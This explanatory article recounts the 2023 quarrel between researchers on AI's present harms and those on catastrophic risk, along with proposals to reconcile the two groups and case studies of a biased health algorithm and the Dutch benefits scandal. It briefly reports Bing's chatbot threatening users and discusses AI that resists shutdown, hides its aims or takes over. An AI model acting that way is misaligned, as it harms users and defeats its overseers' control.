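# The 2023 calls to unite work on AI's present harms with work on its catastrophic risks

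## Who was quarrelling in 2023, and who called for reconciliation?

In 2023 two groups of researchers quarrelled publicly over which dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) deserved attention. Present-harm researchers study and oppose the damage AI systems already do, such as discrimination, wrongful accusation, surveillance and the abuse of workers. Catastrophic-risk researchers try to prevent future AI from causing deaths or a loss of human control on a very large scale, including, at the extreme, human extinction. Two open letters about future AI, in March and May, set off the dispute. A smaller number of people replied that the groups should work together because their problems had the same causes and remedies, and they faced the same opponents.

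Present-harm researchers are usually known as the AI ethics or fairness community, and catastrophic-risk researchers as the AI safety or alignment community. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who went to work on safety at OpenAI in 2022, admitted that he had recently thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were near-synonyms, before he learned that the two communities "despise each other". In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) calls this remark overly pointed but truer than one might wish.

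### Where the two groups came from

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, traced worry about machines beyond human control to I. J. Good, who warned in 1965 that self-improving machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". When early forecasts of human-level machines failed, most AI researchers turned to narrow systems for particular tasks, and some avoided discussing more ambitious AI for fear of losing respectability. The worry returned with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), just as deep learning was making AI far more useful.

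According to Bristow and Thorburn's *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), many catastrophic-risk researchers by 2023 belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available. Many also held longtermist views, roughly that people in the far future count as much as people alive today. Present-harm research grew out of critical theory, the social study of science and technology, and studies of algorithmic bias. Kate Crawford, a present-harm researcher, wrote in the *New York Times* in 2016 that fear of superintelligence was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". This distraction claim, that talk of catastrophe draws attention, money or law away from present harms, came up again in nearly every exchange of 2023.

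In the 2010s, Baum's "presentists" included both Crawford and engineers such as Andrew Ng, who compared concern about advanced AI to concern about overpopulation on Mars. Many such engineers cared about what AI could do and left its social effects to others. They shared Crawford's dislike of doomsday talk but were not necessarily her allies on discrimination or surveillance.

In September 2024, Bristow, Thorburn and a third author, Diana Acosta-Navas, revised the 2023 essay as *Views on AI aren't binary*. They wrote that one root difference between the groups is arguably how likely they think uncontrollable AI is. Catastrophic-risk researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build agents that nobody can control, while present-harm researchers think the chance of this is negligible or zero for the foreseeable future. This leads to disagreements over urgency and funding,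 and to doubts about whether the other side is arguing in good faith. Catastrophic-risk researchers also tend to prioritize the greatest number of people, including future generations, while present-harm researchers prioritize those who carry the heaviest burdens. Baum found it ironic that opposition to racial bias rests on the principle that all lives have equal value, and that longtermists start from the same principle when they set present cases of bias aside for the sake of far more numerous future lives.

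### Why the labels mislead

"Near-term" and "long-term" are old names for the two sets of concerns, but they are inaccurate. Bias and inequality will last for the foreseeable future, as Bristow and Thorburn point out, whereas AI that escapes control might do serious harm within a decade. The names are also unfair to one side, because "near-term" suggests short-sightedness and "long-term" suggests foresight. "Ethics" and "safety" are little better. Longtermism is itself a position in ethics, and using "safety" only for extinction risk implies that a biased policing system does not threaten the safety of the people it singles out.

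Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, had already taken the first pair of labels apart. They found that writers were packing four separate questions into it:

- **Capabilities:** does the research concern today's AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- **Impacts:** does it concern immediate effects on society or effects far in the future?
- **Certainty:** are the effects well understood or speculative?
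- **Extremity:** does the researcher look at effects of every size, or give priority to the very large?

Each of these is a matter of degree, and a single question can concern the present in one respect and the distant future in another. For example, asking whether unfair algorithms now in use could entrench inequality for generations means studying the distant effects of current systems. Prunkl and Whittlestone feared that researchers would neglect such questions because neither label covered them, and they counted most of their own work in this group. The labels had also led people to misread each other's arguments. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom by citing a survey in which few experts expected superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never depended on its coming soon.

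The term "long-term" has since become even odder as forecasts have shortened. The most respected estimate of 2020 put the median date for transformative AI about three decades away, but by 2024 many estimates were under ten years. Häggström, who works mostly on catastrophic risks, proposed dropping the term.

Many people fit neither group. Bristow and colleagues name computer-security specialists, open-source developers, regulators and the "e/acc" movement, whose members want AI to advance faster. The political left and right each include people who take uncontrollable AI seriously and people who do not. Some institutions have spanned both groups for years, including the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, which opened in 2016. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examines who writes papers with whom in the two fields. Only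 4,564 authors in its dataset, or 22 per cent, had contributed to more than one paper, and a single paper is weak evidence for assigning an author to a camp.

### The quarrel of 2023

The dispute became front-page news with the pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. The letter, dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The signatories asked whether humanity should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". They also asked for independent audits, watermarks on synthetic media, new regulators and legal liability for harm, which present-harm researchers wanted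 too. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders had signed by the end of March, according to Goudarzi (2023) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and the total later passed 31,000. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the institute explained that it was not seeking to halt all AI research or the use of systems already on the market.

The first footnote of the letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, as evidence that AI poses profound risks. Its listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected on 31 March. Axbom (2023) reproduced a passage that day in which they described the institute as longtermist and expressed dismay at how many computing professionals had signed. They agreed with several recommendations, including watermarking, but Fox Business' *Tech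 experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quoted them as saying these were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype". They argued that harm follows from the acts of people and corporations that deploy automated systems. Regulators should therefore focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices, according to the summary that Gebru's research institute, DAIR, published with the *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that the letter's priorities served the institute's supporters and that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Reuters noted that Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute.

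The two sides already shared part of a programme in the week they fell out, but they disagreed about how to describe the danger and who stood to gain from that description.

A second warning, the extinction statement, followed on 30 May. Released by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, it was a single sentence declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed, among them the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. TIME's report on the statement noted that the most powerful people at the AI companies had not signed the pause letter. Their signatures this time fed the suspicion that industry was behind the alarm. The statement did not mention present harms, but the center tried to forestall the claim that it was a distraction from them. The Center for AI Safety's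 *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called it crucial to address harms that people were already suffering, and the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, wrote that the choice was "not 'either/or' but 'yes/and'".

Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan answered within a day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important, and that the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and climate change were already present dangers. They also argued that if the executives who signed truly believed current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they ought to shut their data centres and hand everything over to governments. This argument is stronger against the executives than against the academics, many of whom feared systems ten or twenty years off and wanted institutions in place before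 then.

In late June, the *Nature* editorial "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Bender and Alex Hanna made the same argument in *Scientific American* in August, in "AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on that over the End-of-Humanity Hype", citing wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and housing discrimination.

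Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, replied to the editors on 22 July. Huw Price had been academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Matthew Connelly was running it. They thought it absurd to assume that nobody can worry about two things at once. They also linked the two concerns, arguing that if algorithms built to hold people's attention are worsening mental health, every other threat becomes harder to handle. Their main argument came from risk management, where the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone may ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per ten million flights, which they offered as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk for a technology that could end the species. They argued that no scientific discussion had shown AI to be that safe, so *Nature* should not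 have dismissed the danger. This is a sound defence of studying extinction, but it offers much less to present-harm researchers who are short of money and attention, because it leaves open how to divide these between the two kinds of work.

Häggström found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from present-harm researchers, though he had expected them from both sides. Catastrophic-risk researchers seldom asked for less work on bias, though some ranked it below catastrophic risk. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, for instance, called replacement by smarter machines the more serious threat, but said discrimination also needed urgent attention.

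### Bridges proposed before 2023

The 2023 calls for reconciliation had precedents. In 2018 Baum suggested that researchers regroup, with everyone who wanted AI to benefit society on one side and those who pursued it for its intellectual interest on the other. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the perceived divide between those concerns a mistake. They argued that people worried about the distant future should care about present policies and collaborations, because these could shape what happens later, and that people worried about the present could use the first group's forecasting and contingency planning.

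Prunkl and Whittlestone put more emphasis on clear communication. They asked researchers to state which capabilities and impacts they meant, publish the assumptions behind their priorities, and learn the assumptions of those who chose differently. Researchers would still disagree, but their arguments would focus on their real differences. In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas added the idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on what to do without having to agree on the reasons.

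### The calls of 2023

Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in June 2023 with "A note of caution about recent AI risk coverage", written for fellow catastrophic-risk researchers. His reasons for caution were partly tactical. If dangerous AI was more than ten years away, the alarms of 2023 might look silly by 2028, while present-harm researchers would seem to have been right. He advised against antagonising them and listed measures both groups could work on, including outside evaluation of AI systems, liability, and licensing, which would require a regulator's permission to build or release a system. Some readers doubted that the public would feel misled, since AI would keep doing impressive things, and he agreed this was a strong counter-argument.

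Lazar wrote an editorial for *Science* with the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser. Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, who had helped to gather signatures for the extinction statement, defended it in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) while asking for joint work. The Center for AI Safety endorsed other people's proposals in *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*. Encode Justice, a youth organisation that had campaigned against algorithmic bias, wrote a letter with the Future of Life Institute. Anca Dragan, Philip Torr, Stuart Russell, Brauner and colleagues discussed both social harms and loss of control in *Managing AI Risks* (2023).

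At the end of 2023, Bristow and Thorburn surveyed efforts to reconcile the two groups. They cited an article by Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher, a post by the Simon Institute (a Geneva organisation concerned with long-term governance), and a Stanford workshop on the sociotechnical approach, which means studying an AI system together with the people, institutions and incentives around it. They also mentioned informal meetings held alongside both groups' conferences. Most of the written calls came from the catastrophic-risk side or from people outside both groups, and few came from established present-harm researchers.

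| Date | Author | Group (approximate) | Outlet | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Catastrophic-risk | Online post | Build bridges and work together on overlapping measures |
| July 2023 | Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson | Nearer to present-harm | *Science* | Take a sociotechnical approach to AI safety |
| 22 July 2023 | Price and Connelly | Catastrophic-risk | Online essay | Care about both kinds of risk and their connections |
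| 10 August 2023 | Brauner and Chan | Catastrophic-risk | *TIME* | Address shared root causes through four measures |
| October 2023 | Dragan and colleagues | Mainly catastrophic-risk | Preprint | Reorient research and governance towards social harms and loss of control |
| 25 October 2023 | Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute | One organisation from each | Open letter | Enact three US policies against current and future harms |
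| December 2023 | Bristow and Thorburn | Neither | Preprint | Stop sorting people into two camps |
| 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Catastrophic-risk | Its website | Adopt liability, closer regulatory scrutiny and human oversight |
| 2023 | Simon Institute | Catastrophic-risk | Its website | Reduce AI harms and future risks at once |
| 2023 | Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher | Neither | *AI and Ethics* | Resolve the battle over short- and long-term risks |
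| 2023 | Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety | Mixed | Stanford University | Build a shared field of sociotechnical safety research |

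## What did it mean to define AI safety on the public's terms?

On 13 July 2023, six weeks after the extinction statement, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson published *AI safety on whose terms?* in *Science*. Lazar, a philosopher then at the Australian National University, had just co-written one of the sharper replies to the statement. Nelson had led the White House's work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 document on what people should be able to expect when automated systems affect their lives. They wanted AI safety research to limit both the harms of existing systems and the dangers of more advanced ones, and thought its prevailing methods were inadequate.

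### The argument in *Science*

Their argument started with who was setting priorities for AI safety. People had turned to the young field for answers as large language models spread rapidly. The big AI companies were "purportedly investing heavily" in it, while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from current products. The British government had put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce and was planning a safety summit. A handful of companies and governments were therefore setting the research agenda while it was still new.

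Later evidence supports this part of the argument. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the AI safety community, told a Stanford workshop that November that much of the field's research came from AI laboratories or from non-profits funded by effective altruists, according to the summary in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024).

*Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), a reading list from the New York research institute Data & Society, says that a purely technical agenda leaves open important questions about how companies should answer for what they build and who should govern a technology that may transform society. Lazar made a related point later in 2023 with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. According to a summary by Lazar's research group, MINT Lab, they argued that aligning a model protects against accidental harm but not deliberate misuse.

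Lazar and Nelson concluded that "only a sociotechnical approach", one that also studies the people and institutions around a system, could limit both current and potential dangers. The word "only" is defensible if it means that safety needs social knowledge. Any AI that causes a catastrophe will have had a developer with competitors and investors, and somebody will have decided to release it or connect it to something important. But social knowledge is not enough, because understanding a company's incentives does not show an engineer how to detect a model's hidden aims. Lazar seems to have agreed, since he told the Stanford workshop that the best hope lay in combining deep technical work with an equally strong understanding of incentives and power.

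### What changed between May and July

Lazar had been more willing to rank the dangers in May, when he wrote *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* with Narayanan and Jeremy Howard. The three questioned the urgency of extinction and argued that any harm people feared from a rogue AI was far more likely to come first from a "rogue human" using AI. They thought history suggested that the greatest risks come from people who use a technology to gather power and wealth. In their view, the executives who had signed the extinction statement were best placed to do this, and the rules those executives proposed would strengthen their position.

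Much of the essay depended on the forecast that runaway AI was a long way off and would require a scientific advance nobody could yet anticipate. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan thought most signatories believed this. If the forecast was right, they argued, society should deal first with the harms it already understood, and spend less time on what to fear and more on what to do. For them, this meant not only inviting the public to comment on rules for "god-like AI" but also asking whether there was, anywhere, "a democratic majority for creating such systems at all".

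The May essay had ranked AI's dangers, but in July Lazar and Nelson put current and potential dangers side by side and recommended one approach to both. A researcher who thought extinction the most important problem in the world would have had to reject the May essay but could accept their conclusion. Lazar and Nelson shared the essay's distrust of companies that set the terms of their own supervision. They also shared its hope that work on existing systems would prepare society for later ones, which the essay had expressed as a call for institutions able to reduce today's risks and respond to new ones.

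### How a tested model can still do harm

Nelson has since given an example of what technical testing misses. *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance* (Nelson and Green, 2026) discusses young people who formed intense attachments to chatbots, in some cases ending in self-harm or suicide. Nelson supposed that these chatbots had been through some minimal safety testing and were "to some degree, aligned", in that they produced fairly reliable outputs for a range of inputs. She calls this thin alignment.

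The trouble came when competing companies released the chatbots quickly and to almost everyone. People, some of them young and vulnerable, then used them for therapy and companionship, which Nelson considers natural. Few teenagers in crisis would have used the same model if it had been answering questions about tax software, so testing the model alone could not have shown how dangerous its release would be. Nelson's alternative, "thick" alignment, would require developers to consider likely uses and social harms before release, with help from people outside computer science.

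Broader tests that included simulated conversations with distressed teenagers would probably help. But somebody would first have to foresee that distressed teenagers would use the chatbots, and somebody who found a worrying result would need the authority to delay the launch. Nelson's example is also weakened because she presumes, without documenting it, that the chatbots passed their tests.

Research on safety in other industries gives the general point firmer support. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), named after a common measure of a classifier's accuracy, draws lessons for AI from earlier disasters involving both technology and organisations. It mostly recommends changes to management: senior posts for safety staff, rewards for "curmudgeons" who criticise everything, and honest self-examination after near misses. These measures might affect whether a company releases a model, even though they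 would not improve or lower its score.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) goes further and concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms. If safety belongs to a whole system in its setting, nobody can certify the safety of a model that people can use for almost anything. This conclusion is too strong for some catastrophic risks. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen, or that resists being switched off, would be dangerous in a great many settings, and tests of the model itself can reveal much of that danger. The sociotechnical approach adds the most when the same model is harmless in one setting and harmful in another.

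### What "safety" covers

The two groups also used "safety" for different things. The simplest definition, which *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) examines, covers any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, including work on biased hiring software. Yet many safety researchers and organisations describe their goal as preventing catastrophes from future systems. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) had already observed that AI safety researchers studied society only where humanity's survival was at stake.

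Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, showed what the difference meant for policy by comparing two American texts. Nelson's Blueprint defines a safe system as one whose risks, including discrimination, stay acceptably low in ordinary use. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the most powerful models, mainly addressed incidents that cause mass casualties or very large financial losses. A model could comply with one text and still contribute to harms that the other addresses, such as discrimination against job applicants or a disaster.

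Wang called safety a "boundary object", a term from the social study of science for something that lets different communities work together while each understands it in its own way. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the word broadly enough to cover civil rights, lost jobs and biological weapons. This vagueness helps people form coalitions, but Wang saw that it also lets other interests in. Once competition with China counted as a safety matter, limits on chip exports did too, and hardly anyone discussed whether the rivalry might itself make catastrophe more likely. Wang's remedy was to keep asking whose safety a policy protects. Talk of a threat to all humanity can hide the harm that some people already suffer from systems working as intended.

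"Sociotechnical" is now used almost as loosely. According to Data & Society's *Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, the US standards agency NIST called AI systems "inherently socio-technical" in January 2023, six months before the editorial, and the UK's AI Safety Institute used the term a year later to describe its work on advanced AI. An institution can adopt the word without letting anyone new decide what it studies, though Lazar and Nelson could still count the word's spread as progress.

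### Merger or adoption

Lazar and Nelson appeared to ask more of catastrophic-risk researchers than of present-harm researchers. The approach they recommended was largely the one present-harm researchers already used. Catastrophic-risk researchers would have to learn it and share control of their agenda. Present-harm researchers only had to accept that potential dangers also deserved study, although this was a real concession for those who thought uncontrollable AI was a fantasy.

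*Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) was an attempt to put the idea into practice. It collected 15 proposals, mostly from discussions at a 2023 workshop in Berkeley. The 14 contributors included Victoria Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute and Luke Thorburn, who had co-written the essay against binary thinking. They chose proposals that people with different perspectives could support, especially ones that would add knowledge from AI ethics and the social study of technology to existing AI safety work.

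Many of the additions were substantial. Curtis and colleagues wanted researchers to study AI accidents together with the organisations where they happen, find out what support whistleblowers need, and develop ways to require feedback from a wide range of affected people before a powerful system is released. They warned against "democracy washing", in which a company consults the public and then ignores it, and asked for public deliberation with real power over decisions. But they left out proposals that involved no new research, such as creating public institutions or changing how companies are structured. Though reasonable for a research agenda, this limit excluded some of the most direct ways of changing who holds power, which had been central to the May essay.

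Some catastrophic-risk researchers reached similar conclusions independently. In June 2024, Critch told fellow AI researchers in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* that no technical field, including alignment, was sure to help humanity regardless of how others applied the work. In 2025, Casper argued in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* that alignment could make AI safe only if the people in control were reliably benevolent and wider systemic effects caused no catastrophe. He doubted both conditions. Because both writers started from worries about catastrophe, their arguments make adopting the public's terms look less like surrender.

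### Which public?

Nelson's White House team had spent about a year collecting public opinions for the Blueprint, starting with a magazine article that ended with an email address for responses. Fewer people wrote in than the team had expected. Staff also kept two hours free every Tuesday to talk to anyone who asked, and heard from rabbis and high-school students as well as companies. The resulting principles included basic data privacy, notice when AI plays a part in an important decision, and some way to contest the result. The process was much more open than most science policymaking, but people who seek a meeting with the White House are not a representative sample of the country.

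A mathematical argument for including more people came from technical safety research itself. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and Simon Zhuang had studied an agent who cares about several independent things but can write only some of them into the goal a machine optimises. They proved that, under mild assumptions, the machine will eventually leave the agent arbitrarily badly off, because it takes value from whatever the goal omits to gain more of what the goal includes. At the Stanford workshop, Hadfield-Menell applied this result to a group of people who each care about a different thing.

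Suppose that two people share ten units of a resource equally and a machine maximises only the first person's share. It will give her all ten, and the second person will end up worse off than before. Leaving people out of the machine's goal can therefore harm them as well as deny them the benefits. The proof assumes that the things people care about are independent, and Valenzuela and Harding report that audience members questioned how well it applies to real systems.

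Including people still leaves the problem of what to do when they disagree. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans to vote on rules for a language model and propose their own. The two organisations kept the rules that drew enough agreement, then trained one model on them and another on Anthropic's own list. The models performed equally well, and the one trained on the public's rules showed slightly less bias. But critics at the workshop pointed out that keeping only widely accepted rules may favour majority opinion. Google DeepMind researchers instead held focus groups with women and members of three ethnic minorities in the United States, which led the audience to ask whether an AI company should be running such a process at all.

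The American public was less sceptical about extinction than Lazar, Howard and Narayanan. In July 2023, the month of the editorial, YouGov put the exact wording of the extinction statement to 1,001 US voters, and 70 per cent agreed. In 2024, about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared these results with their own survey, taken before and after Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard on the danger of extinction. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 29 raised their estimate of the risk and six lowered it. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60 per cent raised it and nobody lowered it. People who choose to attend such a talk are not typical, but the shift suggests that newcomers' opinions can depend heavily on who has just spoken to them.

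Later polls address the question about a democratic majority more directly. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions on superhuman AI, reported in *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025) that only 5 per cent of 2,000 US adults surveyed supported fast, unregulated development. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30 per cent thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34 per cent would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), based on 1,007 likely voters, found that most preferred measures for safe deployment to a ban or a hands-off policy. Together the polls suggest that Americans would permit advanced AI on strict conditions. Neither poll included people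 in other countries, who would share the consequences.

By autumn 2025, some campaigners on AI's catastrophic risks had also taken up the question of democratic consent. The Future of Life Institute organised a statement that autumn calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and scientific consensus that it would be safe.

The public may want less caution than either group does, which is awkward for both. A majority could welcome facial recognition whose errors mostly affect people outside that majority, or accept a small chance of catastrophe in return for economic growth and better medicine. Present-harm researchers would then have to appeal to rights that a majority isn't entitled to vote away, as Nelson's Blueprint did. Catastrophic-risk researchers would want protection for people in other countries and future generations, who have no vote.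 Public consent can therefore be necessary for building dangerous AI without being sufficient.

### Lazar and Nelson since 2023

Lazar's estimate of the danger has changed a great deal. In April 2024, in *What, if Anything, Should We Do, Now, About Catastrophic AI Risk?*, he still gave priority to the risks of existing systems and their incremental successors. His reason was that people understood these risks well enough to reduce them at a reasonable cost, not that more was at stake. By September 2026, in *Navigating the AGI Reckoning*, he was telling an audience at Johns Hopkins University that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, "might kill us all". He warned them not to dismiss this because it sounded like science fiction.

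This is less of a reversal than it looks. In 2023 he had put present harms first partly because runaway AI seemed to need an unforeseeable breakthrough. By 2026 he thought systems that behave like AGI were very close and that surprisingly few barriers might separate them from superintelligence, which removed much of the case for waiting. He still had political worries, and told the same audience that attempts to avert the worst risks could concentrate authority and damage liberal democracy, and that the first big question was still whether to build AGI at all. In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal also ask whether democracies should allow anyone to pursue it.

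Nelson's position has changed less. She told Green that public distrust of AI came partly from companies and scientists who released a product and then announced that it might drive everyone extinct. In 2025 she proposed a programme on the ethical, legal and social implications of AI, modelled on one that accompanied the Human Genome Project. She wanted community engagement at its centre (Nerlich 2025, *Participation at the core*). Nelson does not expect such work to prevent every harm. The genome programme did not stop a Chinese researcher from editing human genes, but in her view years of ethical discussion allowed the international community to condemn it almost at once. By contrast, people were still arguing over who was responsible in cases involving chatbots and suicide.

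She has nevertheless kept working with people who fear catastrophe. In 2023 she and colleagues from Google DeepMind founded the AI Policy and Governance Working Group because legislators were hearing only from "warring tribes" of researchers. Its members include people worried about existential risk, others worried about present harms, and former policymakers. They have recently been studying how governments buy AI, since a government about to sign a large contract can ask for public benefits in return.

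## Did present harms and catastrophic risks share causes and opponents?

Lazar and Nelson wanted both groups to study AI in the same way. Four weeks later, on 10 August 2023, Jan Brauner and Alan Chan argued in *TIME* that present harms and catastrophic risks had the same causes. Brauner and Chan were doctoral students, at Oxford and at the Montreal institute Mila, who had helped to word the extinction statement. They had most often heard the objection that the statement distracted people from present harms. They replied that the two problems "share a common core", and that treating them as rivals made this core harder to deal with.

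### The argument in *TIME*

Brauner and Chan blamed present harms and catastrophic risks on the same three causes. Developers do not know how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Competition rewards companies for releasing systems before checking them properly. Microsoft, for example, rushed out its Bing chatbot, which then threatened and insulted users. And the people who make such decisions seldom have to answer for the results.

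Brauner and Chan expected AI to become more dangerous as it improved. Companies under competitive pressure would replace expensive workers with AI, cut back on safety testing, build general systems instead of narrow ones that might be easier to control, and let those systems act with less supervision. AI could end up running much of the economy and the armed forces. By then, a system with the wrong goal could push humanity aside or wipe it out. They compared this to climate change, where governments have to deal with air pollution and today's disasters while preventing worse ones later.

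A reader could accept that these causes explain present harms but doubt that they lead to catastrophe. The link to catastrophe depends on a forecast that AI will surpass people at persuasion, planning and invention, which Hinton then expected within five to 20 years. Brauner and Chan also conceded that work on ongoing harms sometimes differs from work on extinction. Their evidence for common causes came mainly from two cases of past harm, and the primary sources support one better than the other.

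### A health algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

American hospitals and insurers use software to pick patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complicated illnesses extra appointments and dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, October 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these tools. Outsiders usually have to guess how commercial software works, but this team had its inputs, its outputs and the quantity it predicted, along with the patients' later health records. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital.

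The software gave every patient a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered anyone above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those who qualified automatically. When the researchers simulated a fairer selection, replacing healthier white patients with sicker Black ones until patients of both races were equally ill at the threshold, the Black share rose to 46.5 per cent.

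The software did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year, and hospitals treated the result as a forecast of medical need. The cost predictions were accurate for both races. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues attributed this gap to poverty, which makes it harder to reach a doctor or take time off work, and to relations between Black patients and the health system, including low trust and doctors' prejudices. Because of the gap, accurate cost predictions were bound to understate Black patients' needs relative to those of equally ill white patients.

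Brauner and Chan described the case correctly, but it only partly illustrates their first cause. The software did what its makers had told it to do. There was also some reason to choose cost as the target, since the programme was partly meant to save money, and a Society of Actuaries review of the ten most widely used algorithms also judged them by how well they predicted costs. Correcting the mistake took no breakthrough in alignment. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models by the same method on different targets. Black patients made up 26.7 per cent of the highest-risk group when the target was the number of chronic conditions that flared up, compared with 14.1 per cent when it was cost. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a later method that can identify the biased target from the records of only 1,024 patients, though it can choose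 a better measure only if someone has already collected one.

Doctors made many of the final decisions, so the study also tested how much their judgment helped. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made the figure 18.3 per cent, which was not distinguishable from the actual figure by more than chance. Choosing the sickest patients at each score would have raised it to 26.9 per cent. Brauner and Chan wanted "meaningful human oversight" of critical decisions, but in this case qualified people with access to the patients' records had corrected very little.

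### The Dutch benefits scandal

Their other case was the Dutch tax administration, which wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and demanded that they repay large sums of childcare benefit. Brauner and Chan wrote that it had relied on risk profiles created with AI and replaced human judgment with AI to be more efficient. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) confirms the number of parents and adds that officials treated dual nationality as a risk factor.

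The Dutch House of Representatives investigated twice. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), its first report, established what had happened. According to AP, the committee found that "an administrative error without malicious intent" could be enough to start a fraud investigation. The government resigned the month after the report. The second inquiry examined how this could have happened. Its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and law", 2024), assigned software a much smaller role than Brauner and Chan had.

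The committee blamed all three branches of government. Parliament had passed laws that made parents responsible for the accuracy of complicated claims, treated mistakes as fraud and exposed people to heavy fines and repayments. The administrative courts knew what these laws were doing to families but failed to protect them. Ministers cut the budgets of the agencies that paid benefits. The agencies then justified new fraud checks by the money the checks would recover, which gave them a reason to look for fraud "even where none existed". Members of parliament and journalists had pressed for a tougher line.

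One of the report's six main findings concerns data and risk profiling. The committee concluded that risk-based checks had violated certain groups' rights to privacy and equal treatment by making them more likely to come under suspicion, and that agencies had done further damage by sharing unsubstantiated risk scores. Amnesty International had described the childcare model in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The model was a self-learning program that scored applications for the risk of error or fraud, and a foreign nationality raised the score. Officials reviewed the high-scoring applications by hand, but nobody told them why the program had selected a family.

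Even if the program had been perfectly fair and had picked out only families who had made a mistake, the law would still have treated the mistake as fraud and demanded the money back. If officials had chosen families by lot, they would have spread the suspicion more evenly, but the chosen families would have faced the same penalties. AI therefore had more influence on which families suffered than on how severely they suffered.

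The scandal is strong evidence of weak accountability, but it fits the other two causes less well. Much of the harshness was deliberate policy, even if nobody set out to ruin innocent parents. The pressure on the tax office came from its budget, not from competitors, so a measure that slowed competition between AI companies would not have relieved it.

### What happens when a goal leaves something out

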